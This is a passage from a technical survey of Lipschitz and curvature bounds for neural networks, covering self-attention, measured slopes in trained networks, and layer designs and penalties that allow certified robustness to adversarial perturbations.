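output_i = V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, where the weights Pᵢⱼ are the softmax over j of xᵢᵀ A xⱼ

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but dot-product self-attention also multiplies the inputs by one another, so large inputs can make the layer steeper. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

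Three one-dimensional tokens with values 0, s and −s, and A = V = 1, are enough to show it. The token at 0 gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If it moves slightly to one side, it gives more weight to the token on that side. Its output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the three values plus 1/3:

slope = 2s²/3 + 1/3

The slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It also changes faster and faster as s grows, so the layer has no finite β over the whole space either.

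### Bounds for limited inputs

On a bounded set of inputs, attention does have a finite constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens with vectors no longer than R,

L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n )

If both matrices have norm 1, this bound is 39 for 100 tokens and R = 1. It rises to 122 with 1,000 tokens, and to about 3,500 with 100 tokens but R = 10. The growth with √n is unavoidable in the worst case at the sequence lengths used in practice. Another bound from the same paper doesn't depend on n, which helps for extremely long sequences, but it grows exponentially with R². With the same matrices, it is 30 for R = 1 and about 39,000 for R = 2.

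On ordinary text, the steepest slope of an attention layer can grow more slowly than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues computed this slope at passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and an untrained copy of GPT-2, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of tokens n, so it doubled when a passage was 16 times as long. Inputs they designed to be steep reached the worst-case growth. In the trained GPT-2, growth could exceed √n even on ordinary text, apparently because longer passages produced token vectors with larger norms.

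Normalization layers keep R bounded, because they place each token vector on an ellipsoid that depends only on learned parameters. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding attention together with RMSNorm, a normalization layer that only rescales each vector's length, by setting R = 1 and adjusting the matrices. This bounds only the attention part. The projection of a vector x onto the unit sphere has slope 1/‖x‖, so without a safeguard the combination can be arbitrarily steep near zero.

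Luo and colleagues compare several bounds on the local Lipschitz constant of attention. One, by Hu and colleagues (2024), contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens, so the factor is 10,100 for 100 tokens. Another, by Yudin and colleagues (2025), depends on how concentrated the attention weights are. The slope of softmax can reach 0.5 when two tokens share the weight equally, but it is at most about 0.02 when one token has 99% of the weight. Because the weights change with the input, a certificate has to bound this slope throughout the perturbation ball.

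Complete language models still lack Lipschitz bounds. *BlockCert* (2025) presents a method for extracting simplified versions of a transformer's blocks, with a machine-checked theorem about how the resulting errors add up through Lipschitz blocks. For real transformers, it treats the Lipschitz property as "a modeling assumption" and certifies local bounds only for selected feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a small language model.

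### Attention layers that do have a global constant

Kim and colleagues restore a global Lipschitz constant by replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between two projected tokens. Distant tokens then receive almost no weight, so they cannot make the layer steep. For the tokens 0, s and −s, with weights proportional to exp(−distance²), the slope is about 1.4 at s = 1 and 1.0 at s = 10. Both tokens must go through the same projection, because with different projections the layer has no finite constant in general. The proven Euclidean bound holds for all inputs, but it grows slightly faster than √n, where n is the sequence length. For 100 tokens and heads (parallel attention units) of dimension 64, it is about 14 times a product of weight norms.

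Brau and colleagues describe two other approaches. One rescales the attention scores. The other, LipsFormer, replaces every unsuitable component. It uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product, and its normalization layer only subtracts the mean.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build each attention and feed-forward block as a gradient descent step on an energy function. If the energy is convex and β-smooth, a step of size at most 2/β never increases the distance between two inputs, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. They prove that their networks can approximate any function in a Lipschitz-constrained class, however many tokens the input has. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce large margins.

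Some designs for certified image classification replace attention with simpler operations. *LipShiFT* (2025) builds a vision transformer around shifts. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control" and scales up a convolution-free network. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What a perturbation ball means for text

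Text, unlike an image, can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. A certificate for a text classifier can still use a ball around the token vectors, although most points in that ball correspond to no text. It covers a word swap only if the new vectors lie inside the ball. Suppose the certified radius is 0.5 and the vectors for "film" and "movie" are 0.4 apart. The certificate covers one such swap but not two, because two swaps move the input by √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57.

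*WARP* (2026) corrects a text transformer's mistakes by changing an inner layer. Its certificate covers a ball around the vector that enters that layer, with a radius equal to the margin divided by twice the product of two weight norms. The calculation leaves out the attention layers before that point, so determining which word changes the certificate covers would also require a bound on how far those layers can move the vector.

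Inserting a word changes the number of vectors, so there is no Euclidean distance between the old and the new input. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) treats a text as a cloud of points and uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the cloud has to move and how far. Adding a word to a 99-word text requires moving only 1% of the cloud. Lipschitz bounds in this distance can therefore apply to texts of different lengths. But if the vectors also encode each word's position, as they do in most transformers, inserting a word at the beginning moves all the other points as well.

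## What has been measured in trained networks

A network's layers determine whether finite constants L and β exist, and its weights determine their size. Theorems describe that size for random weights, as in a network before training, but what is known for trained weights comes mostly from measurements on a limited number of inputs.

### Random networks are nearly linear over short distances

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proves a result about ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights and layers that narrow with depth. For most such networks and most inputs x, a perturbation of Euclidean length on the order of ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of the output, where d is the number of input values. Ignoring constants, this distance is 1/28 of the input's length for a 784-pixel digit and 1/388 for an ImageNet picture.

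A linear function of d inputs with random weights w behaves the same way. Its slope is ‖w‖, but its value at x is usually about ‖w‖ ‖x‖/√d, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to x when d is large. Dividing the value by the slope gives about ‖x‖/√d.

A wide random ReLU network is almost linear over such a short step, despite its kinks. Suppose it has a single hidden layer, and the input moves by ‖x‖/√d at right angles to x. This turns the input by about 1/√d radians, and each unit switches on or off with probability 1/(π√d). For the digit, about 1.1% of the units switch. Each unit's contribution to the gradient has a random sign, so the squared lengths add up, and the gradient changes by √(2 × 0.011) ≈ 15% of its length. (The factor of 2 arises because only half of the units are on initially.) For the ImageNet picture, 0.08% of the units switch and the gradient changes by about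 4%. These figures hold for a direction chosen independently of the weights. An attacker follows the gradient, which depends on the weights, so a proof has to cover that direction too.

In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extended the result to two-layer networks with more units than inputs, and showed that a single gradient step finds the perturbation. In the same year, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri covered networks of any fixed depth and a large range of widths. In their proof, the adversarial examples arise because these networks are very close to linear. Depth must be limited in some way, because they also found that suitably deep random networks can be almost constant. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, proves the ‖x‖/√d distance for random convolutional networks.

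A bound that captured this near-linearity would certify most of the distance to the decision boundary, but that distance is tiny, and low curvature does not increase it.

These theorems all assume independent random weights, and training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another.

### How steep networks become during training

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of the score vector through training. The lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the score vector's Jacobian over the training inputs, and the upper bound is the product of the layers' norms.

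Their simplest networks have one hidden layer and learn MNIST1D, a data set of 4,000 training examples with 40 numbers each. Both numbers grew a great deal between the start and the end of training:

| Hidden units | Growth of the sampled slope | Growth of the product of norms |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

In the wide network, the sampled slope grew four times as much as the product, so the gap between them narrowed. This is possibly because training aligns the directions that successive layers stretch most, which are rarely aligned in random layers.

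The growth slows but continues for a long time. In one run with 256 units, the sampled slope was 0.37 before training, 9.9 after 10,000 passes through the data and 19.4 after 50,000. Late in training it rose roughly as the 0.46th power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplied it by about 1.4. A value of L therefore describes one saved state of a network, and further training can make it out of date.

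Growth in L doesn't necessarily shrink the certificates, because larger margins also keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. Khromov and Singh don't report margins, but they found similar growth in L with squared error. Squared error has fixed targets of 0 and 1, so the margins stay near 1 in a network that fits its training data. Any growth in L after the network reaches that fit reduces m/L.

For ImageNet, Khromov and Singh trained the 50-layer network ResNet50 three times and measured slopes at 200,000 training images. The product of norms was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between it and the sampled slope reached about 40 orders of magnitude. With a gap that large, if the sampled slope would allow a radius of 0.1, the product gives a certified radius of about 10⁻⁴¹, whereas a single step of an 8-bit colour value is 0.004. The product also grew much faster than the sampled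 slope late in training. The fitted growth rates imply that it rose about 19-fold between passes 60 and 90, while the sampled slope rose by about 22%.

Khromov and Singh also measured a 12-layer vision transformer. They could give only a lower bound on its slope, because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The bound comes from a single training run and 50,000 images, and the measurement doesn't limit how far above it the true slope could be. They say the larger models confirm the trends they saw in small ones, and they leave language models to future work. Castin and colleagues measured slopes in BERT and GPT-2, but only for single attention layers, so their results don't fill this gap.

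The computation required limits such studies. For ImageNet, each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing the sampled slope on all 1.2 million training images takes almost as much work as training the network once.

### How close the sampled slope is to the true constant

The two bounds differ by 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is closer to the "effective" Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope among realistic inputs and their surroundings. They don't claim that this bound is close to the global constant, which also covers inputs unlike any image.

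Khromov and Singh first tested whether the steepest slope at the training points is close to the steepest slope anywhere. They used a toy problem with two inputs and three overlapping classes, where they could sample almost everywhere. The steepest slope was 136 at the 45 training points and 144 among a million points covering the whole region, while the upper bound from the product of the layers' weight norms was 389. The slope was steepest along the decision boundary, and some training points lay close to it. Khromov and Singh expect the same of images, since adversarial examples show that the boundary passes near them.

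One ImageNet test used a million new inputs, made by averaging pairs of the 1,000 training images where the network's slope was steepest. The slopes at these inputs were higher than at ordinary images, but less than twice as high. The test used the smaller ResNet18, while the figure of 40 orders of magnitude is for ResNet50.

A third test moved every training image by up to 0.5 in the direction of an adversarial attack, using six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The steepest slope rose in three networks, by at most 4.5%, and fell in the other three.

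None of these tests searched for steep points. The attack looked for inputs with a high loss, and the loss can be high where the scores are not especially steep. A stronger test would look for inputs that maximize the slope, as an attack does for the loss. The blends cover only the midpoints between pairs of images, while a certificate at x concerns the ball around x. Goodfellow's staircase with steep ramps, described earlier, shows that random samples can miss steep regions, although ordinary training may never produce anything so extreme.

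The sampled maximum had also not levelled off. For ResNet18, it depended on the number of images as follows:

| ImageNet training images | Steepest slope found (average) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 221 |
| 100,000 | 235 |
| 200,000 | 249 |
| 400,000 | 262 |
| All | about 279 |

Each doubling added about 5 or 6%. Khromov and Singh compare the smaller samples with the full training set, which shows how much is lost by sampling fewer images, but not how far the full training set falls short of the steepest slope nearby.

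Together, the tests make it likely that the effective constant is within a modest factor of the sampled slope, and very unlikely that it is close to the product of norms. But a certificate requires a sound bound, so a likely value can't support one.

The sampled slope can still rule out certificates above a certain radius. This ResNet18 has a global constant of at least 279, so for an image with a margin of 10, the certified radius based on the whole score vector is at most 10/(√2 × 279) ≈ 0.025, in the units of the network's input. Local constants may allow larger radii for some networks. In the ResNets that Khromov and Singh examined on CIFAR-10, the slopes had a long upper tail, so a minority of images with steep slopes set the maximum, and the networks were much flatter around most images.

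### Width, depth and wrong labels

Making a network wider first raises its steepest slope and then lowers it. The turning point is close to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network has just enough parameters to fit all its training data. For the CIFAR-10 networks used in the adversarial test, with 50,000 training images, the threshold lies at 11 to 12 channels in the first layer:

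| Channels in the first layer | Parameters | Steepest slope at training images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,000 | 634 |
| 10 | 39,000 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,000 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,000 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,000 | 106 |

These figures come from one training run per width, but averages over four runs on CIFAR-100 show the same shape. The loss on test images rises and falls with them, a pattern known as double descent. The usual explanation is that a network near the threshold can fit the data only if its output changes sharply between examples, while a larger one can fit them smoothly. In fully connected networks on MNIST1D, however, the product of norms appeared to rise again at the largest widths.

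Khromov and Singh found that depth had opposite effects on the sampled slope before and after training in fully connected networks with 64 units per layer. Before training, doubling the depth divided the sampled slope by almost 6, which fits the theoretical result that very deep random networks can be nearly constant. After training, doubling the depth multiplied the sampled slope by about 4 and the product of norms by about 10. The sampled slope after training thus grew roughly with the square of the depth, far more slowly than a product in which every layer contributes the same factor above 1. Because training reversed the effect of depth, conclusions about random networks may not carry over to trained ones.

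Training on wrong labels makes a network steeper as long as the network can still fit them. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. At a given width, the sampled slope rose with the share of shuffled labels until there were too many for the network to memorize, then fell. A network that doesn't fit the wrong labels can be flatter. In larger networks, the slope peaked at a higher share of shuffled labels, and the largest networks fitted random labels with gentler slopes than smaller ones did.

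### Measured and proven curvature in small networks

For curvature, Singla and Feizi provide a similar pair of numbers. The lower one is the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the margin at any test image, and the upper one is their proven bound. Both are averages over pairs of classes with at least 100 test images. The networks are fully connected, have 1,024 units per hidden layer and learn MNIST. Singla and Feizi trained them on perturbed images from their own attack, with and without a penalty on the proven bound:

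| Activation and layers | Measured, no penalty | Proven, no penalty | Measured, with penalty | Proven, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Sigmoid, 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Sigmoid, 4 | 87 | 344,000 | 1.7 | 10 |
| tanh, 2 | 13 | 108 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| tanh, 3 | 134 | 17,800 | 2.2 | 11 |
| tanh, 4 | 914 | 37 million | 1.9 | 12 |

Without the penalty, deeper networks are more curved. From two to four sigmoid layers, the measured curvature rises 12-fold, but the proven bound rises almost 4,800-fold, so most of the bound's growth probably comes from the bounding method. The true β lies between the measured curvature and the proven bound.

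The certified radius differs by a smaller factor than β does, because it shrinks no faster than 1/√β. For a margin of 10 and a gradient of zero, the radius would be √(20/87) ≈ 0.48 with β = 87. With β = 344,000, which is about 3,950 times larger, the radius is 0.0076, or about 63 times smaller.

With the penalty, the measured curvature and its proven bound differ by a factor of about 2 to 6, and the measured curvature falls slightly with depth. Deeper sigmoid and tanh networks therefore need not have large curvature, at least on a task as easy as MNIST.

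A separate set of sigmoid networks, which Singla and Feizi trained on ordinary images, shows what this does to certificates. The radii without the penalty are those from the earlier comparison with CROWN:

| Layers | Penalty | Average curvature radius | Average CROWN radius | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0.485 | 0.284 | 54.2% | 76.3% |
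| 2 | Yes | 0.847 | 0.325 | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| 3 | No | 0.069 | 0.246 | 0% | 85.2% |
| 3 | Yes | 1.078 | 0.398 | 88.3% | 91.5% |
| 4 | No | 0.0045 | 0.195 | 0% | 83.3% |
| 4 | Yes | 1.053 | 0.406 | 89.6% | 91.7% |

At four layers, the penalty lengthens the average curvature radius more than 200-fold. The network's actual robustness can't have improved that much, since accuracy under attack rises by about 8 percentage points and the CROWN radius, which doesn't depend on the curvature bound, roughly doubles. So the network becomes somewhat more robust and far easier to certify. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is only 2 points below accuracy under attack, which leaves little room for a better certificate at that radius. These results again concern only the class with the second-highest score.

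At this strength of the penalty, ordinary accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the average radius of similar networks collapses and recovers in the same way, rising from 0.0019 to 0.40 at four layers. But these networks classify only about half of the images correctly, so the results are weak evidence about networks that people would use.

### Slope and curvature of the loss in a ResNet-18

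Srinivas and colleagues measured a more practical network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with softplus of sharpness t = 1,000, which behaves almost like ReLU but has a Hessian everywhere. Their figures are averages over test images and refer to the loss, not to the margins. The last column gives accuracy under an attack of Euclidean length 0.1:

| Training method | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
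|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% |
| Low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| Penalty on the Hessian (CURE) | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
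| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

The second and third methods cut normalized curvature to about a quarter of its original value but leave the gradient norm about the same. They raise accuracy under attack by only about 0.5 and 2 points, respectively, while each method that roughly halves the gradient norm raises it by more than 20 points. This is consistent with the result for random networks that a nearly linear function can still have a decision boundary close to the input.

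A high normalized curvature of the loss doesn't imply a highly curved margin. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Differentiating it twice and dividing by the length of its gradient gives

normalized curvature of the loss = ‖p ∇m ∇mᵀ − ∇²m‖ / g

Here p is the probability of the correct class, and g is the gradient norm of the margin. If the margin is linear, its Hessian is zero and the expression reduces to p × g. A linear margin with a slope of 271 would therefore produce a normalized loss curvature of about 271 at any confident prediction, even though the margin's β is zero. The same kind of term appears with more classes.

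This limits what we can learn about certificates from the table. Part of each curvature figure comes from the steepness of the scores, and we can't separate out that part using the published averages. The same term helps explain why a penalty on the gradient alone reduced the normalized curvature to a third. Srinivas and colleagues had not expected this reduction and suggest a similar explanation.

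Srinivas and colleagues also found that the gradient and Hessian norms of the loss were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while normalized curvature differed by only 2.5% in the standard network. (The formula printed with these figures divides by the test value, which would make the training norms larger. The figures match the text only if the divisor is the training value.) They interpret the difference in norms as a form of overfitting but do not explain its cause. In the two-class case, both norms contain the factor 1 − p, which cancels in their ratio. A network is usually more confident on its training images, so this factor alone could produce a large difference between the two sets. If so, a small Hessian of the loss at training images is poor evidence of a small β for the margin.

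### Smoother activation functions

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) tested whether an activation function with less curvature makes a network less curved and more robust. They start from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' formula for the distance to the boundary of a quadratic function. Its lower bound is the smoothness radius derived earlier, with the largest Hessian eigenvalue at x in place of β. The activation function's second derivative is a factor in a two-layer network's Hessian, so an activation function with less curvature should increase this distance if the margin and the gradient stay the same.

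They trained ResNet-18 networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In a plot of the largest Hessian eigenvalues at test images, activation functions with more curvature did lead to larger eigenvalues. The effect on robustness is less clear:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
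| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3% | 47.2% |
| ReLU | none | 82.5% | 49.3% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5% | 49.3% |
| Mish | 0.6 | 57.0% | 49.2% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |

Singla and colleagues found that less curved activation functions shrink the gap between training and test accuracy from 45 percentage points to 7. Almost all of the reduction comes from lower training accuracy, and test accuracy hardly changes. They describe this as a reduction in overfitting, and their table supports that.

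A second experiment used the activation function x · sigmoid(sx), whose second derivative has a maximum of s/2. Raising s from 0.5 to 10 made this maximum 20 times as large, and accuracy on test images under attack rose from 45.2% to 50.6%. The formula assumes a fixed margin and gradient, but both can change when a network is trained with a different activation function, because its weights also differ.

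On the harder CIFAR-100, less curvature did help by the end of training. Accuracy on test images under attack was 24.3% with SiLU and 18.8% with ReLU. The two were nearly equal when training stopped at the best point, with 25.8% for SiLU and 25.9% for ReLU.

The pattern extends to functions that have no finite β. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fixed number instead of replacing them with zero, so its slope jumps less at the kink. With a multiplier of 0.5, the gap between training and test images was 4 points, compared with 33 for ordinary ReLU. The size of the jump in slope seems to play the same role as the second derivative for smooth functions.

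### Does adversarial training lower curvature?

Two papers from 2019 link robustness to low curvature. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues examined the Hessian of the loss at individual images and reported that adversarial training substantially lowers the curvature. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues examined how far the loss departs from its linear approximation within the perturbation ball. They warn that training against weak attacks can leave the loss highly curved around the training images, a form of gradient masking. Both groups then trained networks with a direct penalty on estimated curvature or non-linearity. According to Singla and Feizi, these networks resisted attacks about as well as adversarially trained ones.

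The ResNet-18 figures from Srinivas and colleagues are consistent with the first claim. Adversarial training cut the Hessian norm of the loss 12-fold, the gradient norm 2.5-fold and normalized curvature about 4-fold. Smaller score gradients also lower the curvature of the loss, so some of the drop in curvature may be unrelated to the curvature of the margins.

Singla and Feizi, however, report high curvature in networks trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for adversarial training. In their four-layer sigmoid network, PGD training raised accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 from 83% to 96%, but certified accuracy at that attack radius stayed at zero. The average curvature radius rose only from 0.0045 to 0.0066. In a two-layer network, the same training increased the average curvature radius more, from 0.485 to 0.827.

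The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The 2019 papers and Srinivas and colleagues measured the loss at or around particular images, and compared adversarial training with standard training. Singla and Feizi measured the margin, and their certificates depend on a bound that must hold for every possible input. They call the curvature high relative to networks trained with their penalty. PGD training rewards correct answers on attacked images but doesn't directly reward smaller weight matrices, whose size determines the proven bound.

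Adversarial training can therefore flatten the loss around images and still leave β, or at least every bound on it that is practical to compute, too large for a certificate. Singla and Feizi's results with attack-based training suggest the same is true of the margin. Without the penalty, the largest measured eigenvalue in the four-layer sigmoid network was 87, about 50 times the value with it. Their tables don't include the same measurement for standard training, so it is unclear whether training on attacked images lowered the margin's curvature. Answering that would require comparing Hessians of the margin at the same images and in the same architecture, with and without adversarial training.

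## Networks trained or built to have small constants

Singla and Feizi's penalty made small MNIST networks far easier to certify, which suggests that networks must be designed to have constants small enough to be useful. A designer can build the network from layers that never increase the distance between inputs, limit the curvature of its layers, or average a classifier's output over random noise.

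### Layers that cannot stretch distances

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. For a linear layer, this means the weight matrix must have a spectral norm of at most 1. Brau and colleagues group the methods for imposing this limit by whether they do so in the loss, in the formula for the weights, or in the optimizer.

Parseval networks, an early design, add the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal, which for a square matrix means W preserves the length of every vector. But training also minimizes the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal. If each of 50 layers has a norm of 1.02, the product of the norms is about 2.7, and a certificate computed with L = 1 could overstate the radius by that factor.

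Formula-based methods let the optimizer adjust free parameters, then use a formula to convert them into weights that meet the limit. The simplest, spectral normalization, divides a matrix by its spectral norm. A matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal becomes one with 1 and 1/3. The bound holds, but the layer shrinks changes along the second coordinate to a third of their size. Ten such layers shrink them by a factor of 59,049, so the network is much flatter in that direction than the bound allows, and its certificates there are loose.

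Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) reduce this loss by dividing each column i of W by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. In the example, this divides the columns by 3 and 1 and gives the identity matrix, which does not shrink any input. AOL also avoids power iteration, which can underestimate the norm.

Other formulas produce exactly orthogonal matrices. The Cayley transform starts from any square matrix θ, forms A = θ − θᵀ, and computes

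W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

In two dimensions the result is always a rotation, and it is a quarter turn if the off-diagonal entries of A are −1 and 1. For convolutions, a Fourier transform splits the layer into one small matrix per frequency, and the method makes each matrix orthogonal. This requires two Fourier transforms per layer every time the network runs.

The third group changes the optimizer. Training starts from orthogonal weights, and each step moves along the curved surface that orthogonal matrices form, so the weights stay orthogonal. LipNeXt, the convolution-free network, works this way. Each of its layers applies an orthogonal matrix to the channels, shifts the result across the image, and applies the inverse matrix. The shift only reorders values, so the whole operation preserves length. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so the validity of its Lipschitz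 constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Some designs build the activation function into the layer. One of them, the convex potential layer, computes

output = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

The layer x − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) takes a gradient descent step of size 2/‖W‖² on the function ½‖ReLU(Wx + b)‖². This function is convex and has a smoothness constant of at most ‖W‖², so the step never increases the distance between two inputs, by the same argument that Furuya and colleagues use for their transformers. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) replace the single factor 2/‖W‖² with a separate factor for each unit.

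These limits may prevent a network from representing some of the functions it needs. A stack of norm-limited linear layers and ReLUs cannot represent |x| with its full slope of 1, because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. The GroupSort activation, which sorts values in small groups, removes this obstacle. Residual networks that keep ReLU can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set of inputs. Brau and colleagues point out that these results cover functions with a single output, and that the case of several outputs, which a multi-class classifier needs, is open.

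### Why the loss has to reward margin

If the score vector has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is m/√2, where m is the margin. Because the constant is fixed, training can enlarge the radius only by enlarging the margin. A radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14, a common choice for CIFAR-10, requires a margin of at least 0.20, and a radius of 108/255 ≈ 0.42 requires at least 0.60.

If an image of a cat scores 1.1 for cat and 1.0 for dog, the prediction is right, but its certified radius is only 0.07. A hinge loss, max(0, √2 ε − m), stays positive until the margin m reaches √2 ε, the value required to certify radius ε. Another method subtracts √2 ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that the correct class has to lead by that amount. Leino and colleagues instead add an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 L ε. The network certifies an image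 at ε exactly when this class doesn't have the highest score.

The softmax temperature also affects how strongly training rewards large margins. With two classes and a margin of 0.2, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 55%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.25 raises this to 69%. At a low temperature, the loss is close to zero once an image has a modest margin, so training concentrates on images that the network still misclassifies. A high temperature continues to reward larger margins on all images, which raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. The logit-annealing loss of BRONet, a recent network, instead reduces the reward for images whose margin already exceeds the target.

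More training data also improves certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite one study in which training on images from a diffusion model added up to 8 percentage points, and another which found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data. Brau and colleagues deliberately do not rank the layer designs by performance, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and the radius to be certified.

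These methods have helped transformers less. Brau and colleagues consider the Lipschitz attention layers described earlier better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. For text, they describe a different method that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of the Levenshtein distance, the number of edits separating two texts. One forward pass then gives a number of edits within which the prediction is certified not to change.

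### Low-curvature architectures

Srinivas and colleagues designed low-curvature networks that limit the slope and curvature of each component. The convolutional and fully connected layers have a spectral norm of 1. The activation function is the centered softplus described earlier, with a sharpness t learned separately for each layer. Lowering t makes the layer closer to linear.

Batch normalization caused trouble. Srinivas and colleagues first rescaled it to a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the networks diverged or failed to train. They settled on a cap γ for each layer's scaling factor, which the network also learns. The training loss then includes the penalty

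λ₁ × (sum of all t) + λ₂ × (sum of all log γ)

The sum of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the product of the caps, so the second term penalizes the layers' combined stretching without growing exponentially with depth. If the whole penalty is zero, the network is linear.

An epoch (one pass through the training data) took about 160 seconds, compared with 100 for the standard network and 500 for adversarial training. The design substantially improved resistance to attack only when combined with a gradient penalty (see the figures in the previous section).

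Srinivas and colleagues measured robustness only with attacks. Their theorem gives an upper bound on normalized curvature, but the bound multiplies each layer's contribution by the layer's width and by the slopes of the layers up to that point. If the slopes of 17 normalization layers were each capped at 2, the caps alone would contribute a factor of 2^17, or 131,072. Reducing the bound during training is useful, but for a network of this size the bound would probably be far too large for a certificate.

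### Curvature bounds that add up

Entesari and colleagues penalize a bound that does give certificates. In the recursion described earlier, Lipschitz constants multiply the layers' curvatures. If all those constants are 1, the recursion reduces to

β of the network = sum of the layers' β

The bound then grows in proportion to depth, but it can still be too large to be useful. Ten tanh layers, each with curvature 0.77, give the score vector a β of at most 7.7, and a margin between two scores a β of at most √2 × 7.7 ≈ 10.9. For a margin of 0.5 with gradient norm 0.5, the smoothness certificate is 0.26, whereas the Lipschitz certificate is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. The smoothness certificate is larger only if the margin's β is below 5.2, so the penalty would have to reduce the layers' average curvature from 0.77 to about 0.37.

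The training loss is a cross-entropy plus λ times the bound on β. An automatic rule raises λ when training accuracy is above 60% and lowers it when accuracy is below, so the results reflect a deliberate choice to give up ordinary accuracy. These are the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over two runs:

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
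| Convolutional, 0.7 million parameters | Standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Lipschitz (LipLT) | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected, 4 million parameters | Standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Lipschitz (LipLT) | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| 1-Lipschitz (SLL), 1 million parameters | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
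| | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

For the 1-Lipschitz network, adding the penalty and using the curvature certificate together raise certified accuracy at 108/255 from 26.5% to 31.6%. The penalty lowers ordinary accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%.

The fully connected network loses no ordinary accuracy, and at the two smaller radii it certifies more images than the 1-Lipschitz one. For this type of network, Entesari and colleagues found that the curvature certificate beat the Lipschitz certificate on every test image. The convolutional network loses the most accuracy, almost 19 points. All of these networks are small, so the table shows the penalty's effect but not how far certified training can go.

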